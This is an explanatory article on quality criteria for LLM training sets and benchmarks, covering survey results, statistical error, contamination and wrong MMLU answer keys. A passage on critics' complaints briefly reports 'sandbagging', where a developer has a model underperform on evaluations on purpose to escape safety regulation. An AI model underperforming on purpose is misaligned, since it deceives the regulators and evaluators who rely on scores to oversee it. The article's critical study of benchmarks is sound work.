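# Quality criteria for the datasets that train and test large language models

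## Training sets, benchmarks and the five criteria

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its developers run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of text, called the training set. For a general-purpose model, this set contains at least billions of tokens. Most developers train in two stages. A long pretraining on broad text gives the model its language and general knowledge, and a shorter post-training on selected examples elicits the behaviour the developers want.

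A benchmark is also a dataset, but its purpose is to test a model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test data and a metric that represents some task or ability, and that a research community shares to compare models. Each item in the test data pairs an input, such as a question, with the output the benchmark's makers want. These outputs form the answer key.

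To produce a score, an evaluator sends every item to the model and collects its replies. A grading program then extracts the final answer from each reply and compares it with the key. In the simplest scheme, the score is the share of items where the two match. Mistakes can enter at any step. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a question whose correct answer is "$4.00" and a grader that accepts only "4", so the grader marks the model wrong even though both the model's answer and the key are correct.

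Developers run benchmarks throughout their work because the tests are cheap and quick, and they advertise the results when they release a model. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark. Buyers use scores as well. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), in which the US standards institute NIST introduces a draft guide, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators are to rely on benchmarks when they decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Most of these people never look at the test items behind the scores.

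### The five criteria

*What Makes a High-Quality Training Dataset for Large Language Models*, by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, reports a 2024 survey in which practitioners rated criteria for training sets. Five of the criteria they rated as important are reliability, relevance, accuracy, compliance and scale. All five also apply to benchmarks, though some apply in a different form.

The practitioners use "reliability" to mean source reliability. A training set has it if the data comes from trustworthy sources and its makers collected, processed and stored it properly. A company building a model for network security might train it on attack logs of known origin or on anonymous forum posts about the same attacks, and the posts would need far more checking. For a benchmark, source reliability means knowing who wrote the items and who verified them. Chemistry questions copied from a revision website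 with no named author lack it, even if every answer is correct.

Statisticians use "reliability" to mean that repeating a measurement gives nearly the same score or ranking. A benchmark can have this score reliability without having a trustworthy source, and vice versa. Thirty questions by eminent chemists would give an unstable ranking of two similar models because there are so few questions, while ten thousand questions from anonymous writers might give a very stable one. von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry*, list repeatability among the design criteria for benchmarks, alongside relevance and fairness.

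Relevance is how closely the data matches the task. Contracts are relevant training text for a model that will review contracts, and film reviews mostly are not. Xie argues in *What is data quality?* that the quality of training data is simply how well a model trained on it performs on the tasks people want it for, so data that is excellent for mathematics may be poor for law. If that is right, developers need benchmarks to tell good training data from bad, and a faulty benchmark will mislead them about their data as well as their models. Xie concedes that choosing data by benchmark results leaks information about the test into training, and recommends setting aside other benchmarks that play no part in the choice.

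For a benchmark, relevance means construct validity, which is whether the test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The bar exam is a standard example. A model may pass it and still be of little use to a law firm, because a lawyer's daily work differs from answering exam questions.

Data accuracy is how correct the items, labels and answer keys are. A model trained on the wrong date for a treaty will tend to learn that date. For benchmarks, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, distinguish a wrong key from a badly written question. In one arithmetic item, the text gives 14 bags of cookies and the question is how many bags there are, but the key is 2, so a model that correctly answers 14 loses a point. Correcting the key repairs that item. Another item refers to ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty by the end, an inconsistency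 that no new key can repair. Machine-learning papers often call a model's score its "accuracy", which can be confused with the accuracy of the data.

Compliance means using the data in line with its licence, copyright law and data protection law. A developer who trains on a newspaper's archive may need the publisher's permission, and a hospital that turns patient records into test questions has to consider privacy law even if no model trains on them.

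Scale is the amount of data, measured in tokens for a training set and in items for a benchmark. Duplication can make this count misleading. Xie imagines a selection program that finds the best page on the web, discovers a million copies of it, and selects them all, producing a large dataset with one page of content. Similarly, an evaluator learns little more from a benchmark with a thousand rewordings of ten questions than from the original ten.

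### Random error

A score can be wrong because of random error or bias. Random error comes from chance, such as which questions happened to get into the test, and can push a score up or down. It makes models harder to compare, but adding test items reduces it. Bias pushes the score in the same direction every time. Adding more items of the same sort makes the score more precise but doesn't reduce the bias.

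Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to put a size on random error. The trick is to treat the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the benchmark's makers could have asked. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

and the 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side. At a score of 80% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points, and the margin is about 3.5 points. With 5,000 items the margin falls to about 1.1. Ten times the items buys only about three times the precision, because n sits under a square root. On HumanEval, a popular programming benchmark with 164 problems, the margin at 80% is about 6 points.

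Comparing two models is harder than measuring one because both scores contain random error. Two models that score near 80%, each on a different set of 500 items, must differ by about 5 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Miller recommends giving both models the same items and subtracting their results question by question, which removes the noise they share. If their results correlate at 0.5, the required difference falls to about 3.5 points.

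The simple formula can understate the standard error when a test asks several questions about one passage, as reading tests often do, because a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. Miller found that on one such test, DROP, the standard error was three times what the formula gave. The formula also fails for extreme scores. A model with a perfect score gets a standard error of zero, even if the test has only twenty items. In such cases, statisticians use the Wilson interval instead, as *Unlocking Complex Visual Generation via Closed-Loop Verified Reasoning* (2026) does for its 553-prompt benchmark.

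A model may also answer the same question differently on different tries. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 language-teaching tasks, runs each task three times and splits the error into a part due to the choice of tasks and a part due to variation between runs. Repeating the tasks reduces only the second part. In one of Miller's examples, where questions are spread evenly from very hard to very easy, a second try at each question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and further tries can cut it by at most two thirds in total.

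The right margin of error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes a model's performance on the exact questions in a benchmark from its expected performance on the wider population of similar questions. For someone interested only in the exact questions, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, so the simple formula gives too wide a margin. Most people who read a score want to know about the wider population, and there evaluators cannot distinguish some pairs of models that clearly differ on the exact questions.

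### Bias and contamination

Benchmark bias is a systematic error that favours some models or some answers for reasons other than the ability under test. The grader that rejects "$4.00" is a small example. It penalises models that keep the dollar sign, and adding ten thousand more price questions would not remove the bias. Labelling mistakes can also be systematic. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) points out that some items are harder to label than others and some annotators are consistently less careful, yet much of the literature treats labelling mistakes as random noise.

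Contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their solutions in a model's training data, is another source of bias, and it usually raises scores. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, illustrate it with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other by having seen the answer key. An examiner could not tell them apart from their scores alone. The leaked items do not have to be exact copies. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes experiments in which altered copies of test items raised performance almost as much as clean data of the same kind.

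The obvious defence is to keep test data secret, and NIST has set up a programme that tests models on unseen data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Angulo and colleagues argue that a private test set prevents only direct leaks. A secret medical question written from a published case report is still compromised if the report was in the training set, and a new word problem may follow a template that appears thousands of times in the training data. They also extend the term to cover a model that finds the answers during the test, for example by searching the web.

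### Wrong keys and the noise ceiling

Wrong keys are a bias too, and simple algebra shows whom they hurt. Let a be a model's true ability, meaning the share of sound items it gets right. Let e be the share of items that are faulty, and q the chance that the model's answer happens to match a faulty key. The measured score is then

a(1 − e) + eq

A model earns points through ability on the sound items and by chance on the flawed ones. If e is the share of flawed items, a is the model's true accuracy and q is its chance of scoring on a flawed item, its measured score falls e(a − q) below its true accuracy. Among models with the same q, the strongest therefore lose the most.

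Take two strong models with true abilities of 98% and 95%, and a benchmark in which a tenth of the items are faulty.

| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ability | 98.0% | 95.0% | 3.0 points |
| Score if both match a faulty key 10% of the time | 89.2% | 86.5% | 2.7 points |
| Score if A matches 5% of the time and B 30% | 88.7% | 88.5% | 0.2 points |

With equal luck, the gap shrinks by only a tenth, but random error is larger for scores near 88% than for scores near 97%. With 500 items for each model, the margin on the difference grows from about 2.3 points to about 4.0, so a gap that a clean benchmark would have detected can no longer be distinguished from random error. The last row of the table is worse because Model B shares some of the key-writers' misconceptions and earns points for them. The two models then look the same, even though B makes two and a half times as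 many real mistakes.

Faulty items also limit the score a model can earn by ability alone. This limit, called the noise ceiling, is 90% here, or slightly more with lucky matches. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil phone call has finished talking, used two sources for each label. It estimates that 99.3% of the labels were right where the sources agreed, which was on 62.3% of the test clips, and 93.5% where they disagreed. The weighted average is 97.1%, and a model that scored much higher would be agreeing with errors in the labels. The estimate is rough because it rests on 197 clips and one listener.

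A co-creator of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, argues in a post hosted by NYU that even a benchmark with many mistakes can rank models properly up to its ceiling. Models can also score above that ceiling if the mistakes in the answer key are predictable, because q in the formula then rises. Such a score is partly evidence that the model has become good at guessing question writers' mistakes.

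### Saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest score it seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but score lower, they call this stagnation, which a better generation of models may end. Whether a benchmark counts as saturated depends heavily on how far apart two scores must be to count as different. For their index, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating, so a benchmark of 1,000 items counts as about 32. Scores near 90% on that benchmark must then be about 15 points apart to count as different, compared with 2.6 points under the ordinary formula.

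Saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, but it is hard to be sure. Vendrow and colleagues write that researchers usually retire a benchmark once scores plateau around 90 or 95% and blame the remaining errors on bad labels. Some of those errors may be the model's own, but nobody can tell until someone corrects the labels.

### What critics have catalogued

These calculations are useful only if the items test something worth testing, which many critics doubt. Eriksson and colleagues, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that focus on the shortcomings of benchmarks, and sorted the complaints into nine groups. They started with well-cited critiques and followed the citations outwards, so their review shows what can go wrong but not how often.

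Several groups of problems concern the dataset itself. Makers often fail to document who created a benchmark, when and how. Most benchmarks cover text, and safety tests are almost all in English. Some benchmarks are too old for current models or already saturated. Weak construct validity is a separate group, but its most vivid example is listed under careless data collection. A model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays was detecting the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them.

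The remaining complaints are mostly about the people around the dataset. Companies use scores as marketing, which gives them little reason to look for flaws. Researchers adopt a benchmark because earlier papers used it, whether or not it suits the question. Critics also point out that nobody can write test items for dangers they have not foreseen. Once a score becomes a target, developers find ways to raise it that have little to do with ability. They may also want to lower it. The review describes "sandbagging", in which a developer has a model underperform on purpose, for instance to escape safety regulation. Because the fault in that case lies outside the data, a benchmark could satisfy all five criteria and still produce a false score.

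## The 2024 survey of 219 practitioners

The five criteria come from a study that Yu and colleagues, a team from Huawei and universities in China, Canada and Australia, presented at a software engineering conference in October 2024. Many leading developers publish little about how they build their training sets and even less about why, so the team asked practitioners what they look for in a dataset.

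The study began with 13 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. Eleven interviewees worked in industry, at companies including Microsoft, Huawei, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and two were professors. The interviewer asked an open question about what makes a training set good, then used a list of ideas from earlier papers to raise anything the interviewee had not mentioned. The resulting 18 characteristics therefore come from both the interviewees and the literature.

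The team then put all 18 characteristics into an online questionnaire, in English and Mandarin, that took five to ten minutes. Respondents rated each one from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important) and could explain their ratings. Contacts at AI companies passed the questionnaire to colleagues, which brought in 102 responses. Another 121 came from emails to 10,891 people who had contributed to language-model projects on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. The team dropped three responses that took less than two minutes and one from a person outside the field. That left 219 respondents in 23 countries. The largest numbers came from China and the United States.

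### The ratings

| Tier | Characteristics, with average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reliability 4.71, relevance 4.70, accuracy 4.65 |
| 2 | Compliance 4.49 |
| 3 | Accessibility 4.37, documentation 4.32, large scale 4.30, diversity 4.30 |
| 4 | Knowledge content 4.26, wide range of sources 4.25, absence of low-quality documents 4.19, privacy protection 4.18 |
| 5 | Absence of toxic data 4.05 |
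| 6 | Completeness 3.83, balance 3.76, consistency 3.71, absence of duplicates 3.70 |
| 7 | Timeliness 3.53 |

The tiers come from the Scott-Knott Effect Size Difference test, which ranks the characteristics by average rating and cuts the list at the point that best separates high ratings from low ones. If the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, the test cuts each part again in the same way, and it stops when no further cut produces such a difference. It also merges neighbouring groups whose difference is too small to matter in practice.

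The order within a tier means very little. Reliability averaged 0.06 points higher than accuracy, but with 219 respondents, chance alone can move such an average by roughly a tenth of a point.

The five criteria include scale, even though accessibility and documentation rate slightly higher and diversity ties with it. The test puts all four in the same tier. Choosing scale is defensible because it is a property of the data itself, while accessibility and documentation mostly concern how easily others can use a dataset. But documentation is more important than its absence from the list suggests. Without it, outsiders can't check where the data came from or what licence covers it, so they can't verify source reliability or compliance.

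The 4.70 rating for relevance applies only to domain-specific models, such as a model for medical questions, because the questionnaire defined relevance only for models of that sort, which 89% of respondents work on. For general-purpose models, respondents instead rated diversity (4.30) and the range of sources (4.25), so those are the ratings that apply to pretraining a general chatbot.

Respondents could also rate every criterion as important without trading one against another, and they largely did. Even timeliness, the lowest-rated criterion, scored above the midpoint of the scale. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose, for example, between checking a million documents carefully and collecting a hundred million more. The ratings don't measure how much accuracy a practitioner would give up for more data.

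Yu and colleagues received questionnaires from about 1.1% of the people they emailed. They suspect that company confidentiality rules kept some people from replying, but interest in the subject probably mattered too. If people who care a lot about data quality were more willing to answer, all 18 ratings are too high, though the order of the characteristics might still be correct.

The order depends more on the kind of work respondents do. Most of them (92%) fine-tune models, adapting an existing model with a fairly small set of examples, while 43% train models from scratch or continue someone else's pretraining. Someone choosing a few thousand examples can demand more accuracy than someone downloading much of the web. The survey found no significant difference between the two groups, but at least four fifths of the smaller group must also belong to the larger one, so the comparison had little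 chance of finding any. The only significant difference was between open-source developers, who chose "important" or "very important" in 81% of their ratings, and developers of proprietary models, who did so in 75%.

### Reasons and dissents

Respondents who valued reliability mostly argued that bad sources mislead the model. Some added that developers who trust a source can spend less money checking it. Those who valued relevance said that a model picks up a profession's vocabulary from professional text, and that irrelevant text wastes training time. On accuracy, one respondent wrote that when a well-trained model misbehaves, the usual cause is mislabelled facts or a pattern that annotators introduced unintentionally.

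Respondents gave more practical reasons for valuing compliance. One noted that every large language model in China has to pass a regulatory audit, and others mentioned copyright and users' privacy. Nobody seems to have argued that compliance improves a model's performance. Compliance is in the second tier because a developer who ignores it may be unable to release the model.

Respondents disagreed about the importance of dataset size. Supporters of larger datasets said that more examples give a model a broader view and make it less likely to memorise the ones it has. Critics cited Phi-1 and Phi-2, two small Microsoft models whose makers relied on carefully selected, textbook-like data, as proof that correctness matters more than quantity. Another respondent, who thought the models were Google's, used them to argue against cleaning, saying that they can give wildly wrong answers to badly phrased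 questions, perhaps because their training data contained too little informal or clumsy text. Both views could be right, since a model may learn more per token from clean data and still be unprepared for the way people type.

Respondents had a similar disagreement about toxic data, which in the questionnaire included pornography, violence, biased text and insecure code. Most wanted it removed, but a few would keep some so that the model can recognise such material and decline to produce it. This works only if training also teaches the model that the material is unacceptable, which raw web text alone does not do.

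The criteria at the bottom of the table received low ratings largely because respondents believed that models can handle flawed data. Respondents said that a model can work around missing fields and mixed formats, and that a developer can supply recent facts by connecting the model to a search engine. Several said that models can also work around duplicates, and some thought that repetition might even help a model learn a pattern. Others wanted duplicates removed because they make training slower and more expensive.

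These are all claims about cause and effect, and the survey tested none of them. For example, the low rating for duplicates fairly reflects what bothers these practitioners, but it is weak evidence about what duplicates do to a model. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019), which describes a program for turning raw web pages into training text, reports that repeated paragraphs made up 70% of a monthly snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A respondent who fine-tunes on a few thousand hand-picked examples may never have seen duplication on that scale.

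### What practitioners do to their data

The questionnaire also asked what respondents do to a training set before using it. Of the 219, 90% described their methods, 7% said their team does something but could not give details, and 3% do nothing. Most of the methods correspond to one of the rated characteristics, so readers can compare what respondents say matters with what they do.

| Method | Share of respondents | Matching characteristic | Rating |
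|---|---|---|---|
| Remove low-quality documents | 62.2% | Absence of low-quality documents | 4.19 |
| Remove duplicates | 50.5% | Absence of duplicates | 3.70 |
| Remove toxic data | 44.1% | Absence of toxic data | 4.05 |
| Remove sensitive data | 37.8% | Privacy protection | 4.18 |
| Remove unauthorised content | 25.7% | Compliance | 4.49 |
| Standardise formats | 22.5% | Consistency | 3.71 |
| Balance the data | 20.3% | Balance | 3.76 |

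Yu and colleagues describe the popularity of the methods as quite consistent with the ratings, apart from data balancing, but this is hard to see in the numbers. Half of the respondents remove duplicates, which they rated second to last, and only a quarter remove unauthorised content, although compliance was rated fourth. The effort involved probably explains some of this. A program can easily find identical paragraphs, but deciding whether a web page is lawful to use may take a lawyer. Some developers may also avoid unauthorised material when they collect the data, and so have none to remove later. Still, the typical respondent may not check for compliance, despite its rating of 4.49.

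One further method, which 15.8% of respondents reported, is to "delete text data with low perplexity". This appears to be a mistake. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gave the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one in fifty has a perplexity of 50 on that text. Better predictions give a lower perplexity.

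One respondent, a developer at a company, said the team follows CCNet and removes text with low perplexity. In CCNet, however, low perplexity is a good sign. Wenzek and colleagues trained a simple model on Wikipedia articles to predict each token from the four before it, so web text with low perplexity under that model resembles Wikipedia. They sorted the pages in each language into three equal parts by perplexity and found that well-written journalism landed in the lowest part, while pages stuffed with keywords had high perplexity. To check the sorting, they trained another program on each part of the English text and tested it on word analogies. It scored 77.9% after training on the lowest-perplexity part and 62.0% after training on the highest.

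Wenzek and colleagues didn't use perplexity to delete any text. Some good text, such as blog comments and specialist forums, had high perplexity only because its vocabulary differs from Wikipedia's, and they thought it might be useful to somebody. Other teams use the method as a filter. *CCMatrix* (2019), which searched the same web data for pairs of translated sentences, describes the step as keeping only documents with low perplexity. A developer might want to delete extremely predictable text, such as boilerplate that repeats one phrase, but that is a different technique. Anyone who applied the survey's wording to a CCNet-style model would delete the journalism and keep the keyword lists.

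The numbers for this method are also inconsistent. The paper reports that 49% of proprietary developers and 21% of open-source developers use it. Given the sizes of the two groups, the overall share should be about 32%, twice the reported 15.8%. The wording is probably backwards as well, so it's impossible to know what respondents meant when they ticked the box. None of this affects the ratings, which came from separate questions.

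### How they judge quality

After cleaning a dataset, 62% of respondents look through it by hand, about half calculate a numerical measure of quality, and 43% chart the data. Fewer train a classifier to separate good text from bad (27%), a technique that leads to automated quality scores, or use open-source checking tools (20%).

A more direct method, which 29% use, is to train a small language model on the cleaned data and another on the original data. If the first performs better, the cleaning worked. This applies Xie's idea that the quality of training data is the performance of the model trained on it. The method is much more common among proprietary developers (43%) than open-source ones (14%), perhaps because a company about to pay for a very large training run has more to lose from bad data.

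Respondents could describe their difficulties in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into seven groups. The largest, with 24 mentions, was the lack of a standard procedure for cleaning data from different sources. Another 21 respondents did not know how strictly to filter. Strict filters remove useful text along with junk, and a code filter based on a project's popularity will discard good programs that few people have noticed.

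The other five difficulties concern the judging itself, and respondents complained about nearly all the popular methods. Numerical measures drew 23 mentions, because they rarely capture what a text means and a measure that suits one field may not suit another. Manual inspection drew 19, because it is slow, its results depend on the inspector, and it covers only a sample that may not represent the rest. Eleven respondents complained about classifiers, which reject good documents without explanation and tend to favour text that resembles their training data. Nine found free-form text hard to assess. Eight doubted the small-model test because nobody has proved that its results carry over to large models, and one had seen data improve a small model but not a large one. These counts are low for a survey of 219, but they come from an open question, so someone who wrote about classifiers may have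 been just as unhappy with manual inspection and not mentioned it.

### Agreement about words

Practitioners agree less than the high ratings suggest. *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (Qian, Reif and Kahng, 2024) reports interviews with ten Google employees who build datasets for language models or tools for examining them. All ten called data quality a challenge in their work, but they had no shared idea of what it was. One said that people disagree about whether the same data is good and that there is no objective standard for deciding.

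The two results are compatible because the groups had different tasks. The survey respondents read a definition of accuracy and rated its importance, and it is easy to agree that data should be free of errors. The people at Google were discussing particular datasets, such as a collection of prompts or a set of safety examples, and had to say what would count as an error in them. The survey respondents raised the same problem when they described their difficulties.

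Without a standard, all ten Google employees relied on scanning the data by eye in spreadsheets. One described reading the first ten examples and perhaps a few from the middle, which would miss most rare faults. If 2% of the items in a dataset are wrong, a random sample of ten contains no wrong item about 82% of the time, and the first ten rows are usually not a random sample. One model developer assumed that the data team had already fixed everything, and looked at the data only if the trained model behaved strangely. This habit can catch faults that make a model visibly worse, but not those that make it look better, such as contamination.

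Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) returned to the same interviews in *The Evolution of LLM Adoption in Industry Data Curation Practices* and added a study of 12 practitioners who tried out new tools. By then Google's teams had begun to use language models to label data, and they ranked datasets by how much they trusted the labels. Subject experts make the "golden" sets, while models do most of the labelling in "silver" ones. Teams of experts check a "super-golden" set with unusual care. Comparing models' labelling with people's requires a super-golden set, because errors in an ordinary golden set would count against a model that had labelled those items correctly.

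Ten people at one company can't show how common these habits are. But Google has more money and expertise than most organisations that build datasets, so a lack of resources is unlikely to explain why it has no standard.

### What users of benchmarks say

The survey asked only about training sets for text models, and people who work with benchmarks may not give the same ratings. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022) offers one of the few direct comparisons, a survey of 61 people who work on programs that generate text, about half of them in academia. Of these, 87% said that evaluation datasets always or often need a quality check, while 71% said so of training sets. The difference makes sense, because a few wrong items among billions of training tokens will usually do little harm, but a few in a test of 200 questions can change which model scores highest.

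Zhou and colleagues say that such checks rarely happen, but their evidence is weak and consists mainly of an interviewee wondering whose job it is to validate all these datasets. They have better evidence of a related problem, which is that 59% of their respondents always or often use datasets built for a different task. This puts construct validity at risk even if every answer in the key is correct. All of this predates the spread of chatbots, and the sample was small.

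A more recent study, *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026), is about leaderboards, the public rankings that developers and journalists quote. Of the eight computer science researchers interviewed, seven said that companies can tune a model to do well on a fixed benchmark. Seven chose their models mainly on the advice of colleagues. One said they did not understand what a score of 68% or 72% on a well-known test would mean. All eight preferred rankings in which people vote on the models' answers, though five pointed out that votes can be manipulated too.

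The paper's main claim, that all eight researchers distrust leaderboards and use them anyway, seems too strong. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the interviewers showed them examples. Only three described using a ranking to narrow down their choice of model. The claim fits those three well, but the others were mostly giving first impressions.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports a further problem for people who build products. It draws on interviews in 2025 with 19 practitioners, most of whom build applications on other companies' models. Many could collect test results but couldn't act on them, because a wrong answer might come from the wording of the prompt, the system that looks up documents, or the model itself. A more accurate answer key would not help them identify the cause. They relied heavily on informal inspection,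 or "vibe checks", just as the Google employees did. Van der Maden and colleagues defend this as a necessary response to programs whose output varies and whose quality is hard to define. Informal inspection is reasonable for a team trying to find out what is wrong with its own product, but it's a poor basis for comparing models, since two people's impressions may not agree and neither has a margin of error.

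The most common complaint about benchmarks is lack of relevance. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in research, product development or policy, or had decided against using them. The researchers were fairly content, because they mostly wanted to know whether a new method beat an old one. People in product and policy work needed to know whether a model was good enough for a particular use, and they seldom thought a public benchmark could show this. An interviewee who studies medical uses had found that multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to how a model will do in a clinic. Speech recognition was an exception, because its standard measure counts the words a system gets wrong, which is very close to what a user cares about.

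These interviewees gave more weight to bad scores than to good ones. A poor result could end a project, but a good result rarely got a model released. This makes sense if the main worry is contamination, because a model that does badly even with leaked answers is probably weak. A low score is weaker evidence when the answer key may be faulty, since the model may have lost points for correct answers.

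Few people check benchmarks for these faults, even though the questions are often public. One software developer told Hardy and colleagues that anyone who reads through MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, will find many irrelevant questions and some that are plainly wrong.

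## Wrong answers in the MMLU answer key

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is meant to measure how much a model learned in pretraining about the subjects people study at school, at university and for professional exams. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* because models were reaching human scores on other language tests within about a year of the tests' release. It has 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.

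Students collected the MMLU questions by hand from free websites. Some came from practice tests for American graduate-school and medical licensing exams, others from undergraduate courses or from quizzes for readers of Oxford University Press books. To test a model in 2020, an evaluator gave it up to five solved examples followed by the new question, and took as its answer the letter from A to D to which the model assigned the highest probability. The answer key is therefore a list of letters, and an error in copying one letter makes the answer to that item wrong.

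In early tests, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, and the three smaller versions scored about 25%, which is what guessing gives. Errors in the answer key barely affect scores that low. By early 2025, as Vendrow and colleagues note, the best models had passed 90%, and at that level a few percent of faulty questions can account for most of the points a model loses.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8% on MMLU. Where they could, they used the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile of the real exam (about 87% for medical licensing), and they made educated guesses for the rest. Those candidates were graded against the official keys, while a model is graded against the students' copies, so a model that scored 89.8% was probably already doing better than the experts in this estimate.

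### The expert review

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions from every subject, 5,700 in all, to create MMLU-Redux. An expert first checked whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and then whether the answer key gave that option. Where possible, the experts also traced the question to its original source. The paper sorts the faults into five kinds.

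| Fault | Typical case |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | An econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which is missing |
| Unclear options | Copying has split one option into two |
| No correct option | The right answer vanished when someone cut five options to four |
| Several correct options | One option is a synonym of the answer in the key |
| Wrong key | The source gives B, but MMLU gives C |

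Gema and colleagues found faults in more than 9% of the questions they checked. They estimate a rate of 6.49% for MMLU as a whole, presumably because subjects differ in size and the worst ones are small. At that rate, the noise ceiling is about 93.5%. A commenter on an early forum post about the problem, *Broken Benchmark MMLU*, had guessed that the rate was 1 or 2%.

Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of its 100 questions. About 30 of these had a wrong key, often on an easy question such as the definition of a pandemic, so the likely cause is bad copying from the textbook. For one question, the answer marked correct is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. In college chemistry, some questions ran over several lines in the source, and when they were copied, the end of the question became option A and option D was lost. Other chemistry keys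 contradict their source for no known reason. MMLU's makers documented little about how students collected the questions, so nobody can trace these errors to a particular step.

Annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a question was faulty. In five subjects, three annotators judged the same questions, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether a question had any fault, kappa was 1.0 in formal logic but 0.67 in virology. This disagreement makes the 57% figure for virology less certain, and because the sample was 100 questions, the figure also has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Virology would still be the worst subject at the bottom of that range.

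### Rankings after correction

Gema and colleagues then compared ten leading models on all questions and on the sound ones alone, in five of the subjects with many faults. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model, rose from eighth among the ten to a four-way tie for first. Gema and colleagues present this, their most striking example, as a rise from 16th to first, which overstates the change because the 16th place comes from a public ranking of dozens of models.

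The scores were also very close. With the original key, all ten models scored between 55% and 60%. Removing the faulty questions left 43, of which the top model answered 40 correctly (93%) and the bottom model 37 (86%). That difference of three questions is too small to establish an order among ten models.

Some of the other jumps must have a different cause. In human sexuality, an older GPT-4 fell from 91% on all questions to 43% on the sound ones. Even if the model had matched every faulty key, at least 84% of the questions would have to be faulty to explain this drop, far more than in virology. Perhaps the model declined to answer questions about sex in one of the two runs, or the grading program could not parse its replies.

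There is much better evidence that errors in the answer key changed the level of the scores. The original virology results suggested that the best models of 2024 knew the subject badly, but they could answer about nine in ten of the questions without errors.

In professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the key, which would be contamination. That is plausible in formal logic, where many keys are wrong. One key lists the formula (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although the two mean the same thing. In law, however, faulty questions often don't name a jurisdiction, and a model that applies American law will match the key without having seen it.

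### Twelve models against the key

Expert review is slow, and most of MMLU has never had it. In a preprint of 1 December 2026, described in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used language models to find wrong keys. They ran 5,406 questions through twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and picked out those on which all twelve agreed on an answer that differed from the key.

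On 69 questions, the models all chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. MMLU-Redux had already found the key wrong on 34 of these, and Yue and Vance found it wrong on 29 of the other 35. They could not resolve the last six. The key was therefore wrong on all 63 resolved questions, and the models' answer was right on 61 of them. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an answer that neither the key nor the models had given. Even if the key is right on all six unresolved questions, it was wrong on 91% of the 69.

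One of the 69 asks what happens to American net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone in the United States imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. Economists calculate GDP as

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

where C is consumption, I investment, G government spending, X exports and M imports. Suppose a household pays $500 for the system. Consumption rises by $500 and so do imports, which means that net exports (X − M) fall by $500 and the two changes cancel. GDP doesn't move, as one would expect, because it measures what the country produces and the system was made elsewhere. A student arrives at the key's answer by subtracting the import and forgetting that consumption already includes it.

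On each of the 61 questions, every model lost a point for a correct answer, which lowers its score by 1.1 percentage points in total. These errors can't affect the order of the twelve models, because all twelve lost the same points, but they do distort comparisons with weaker models and with human experts. The preprint's argument, as EconoTimes reports it, that such keys weaken comparisons between models therefore doesn't apply to the ranking of these twelve. A wrong key can reorder strong models only if some of them match it, and a search for questions where every model disagrees with the key can't find those errors.

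### Wrong keys that agreement misses

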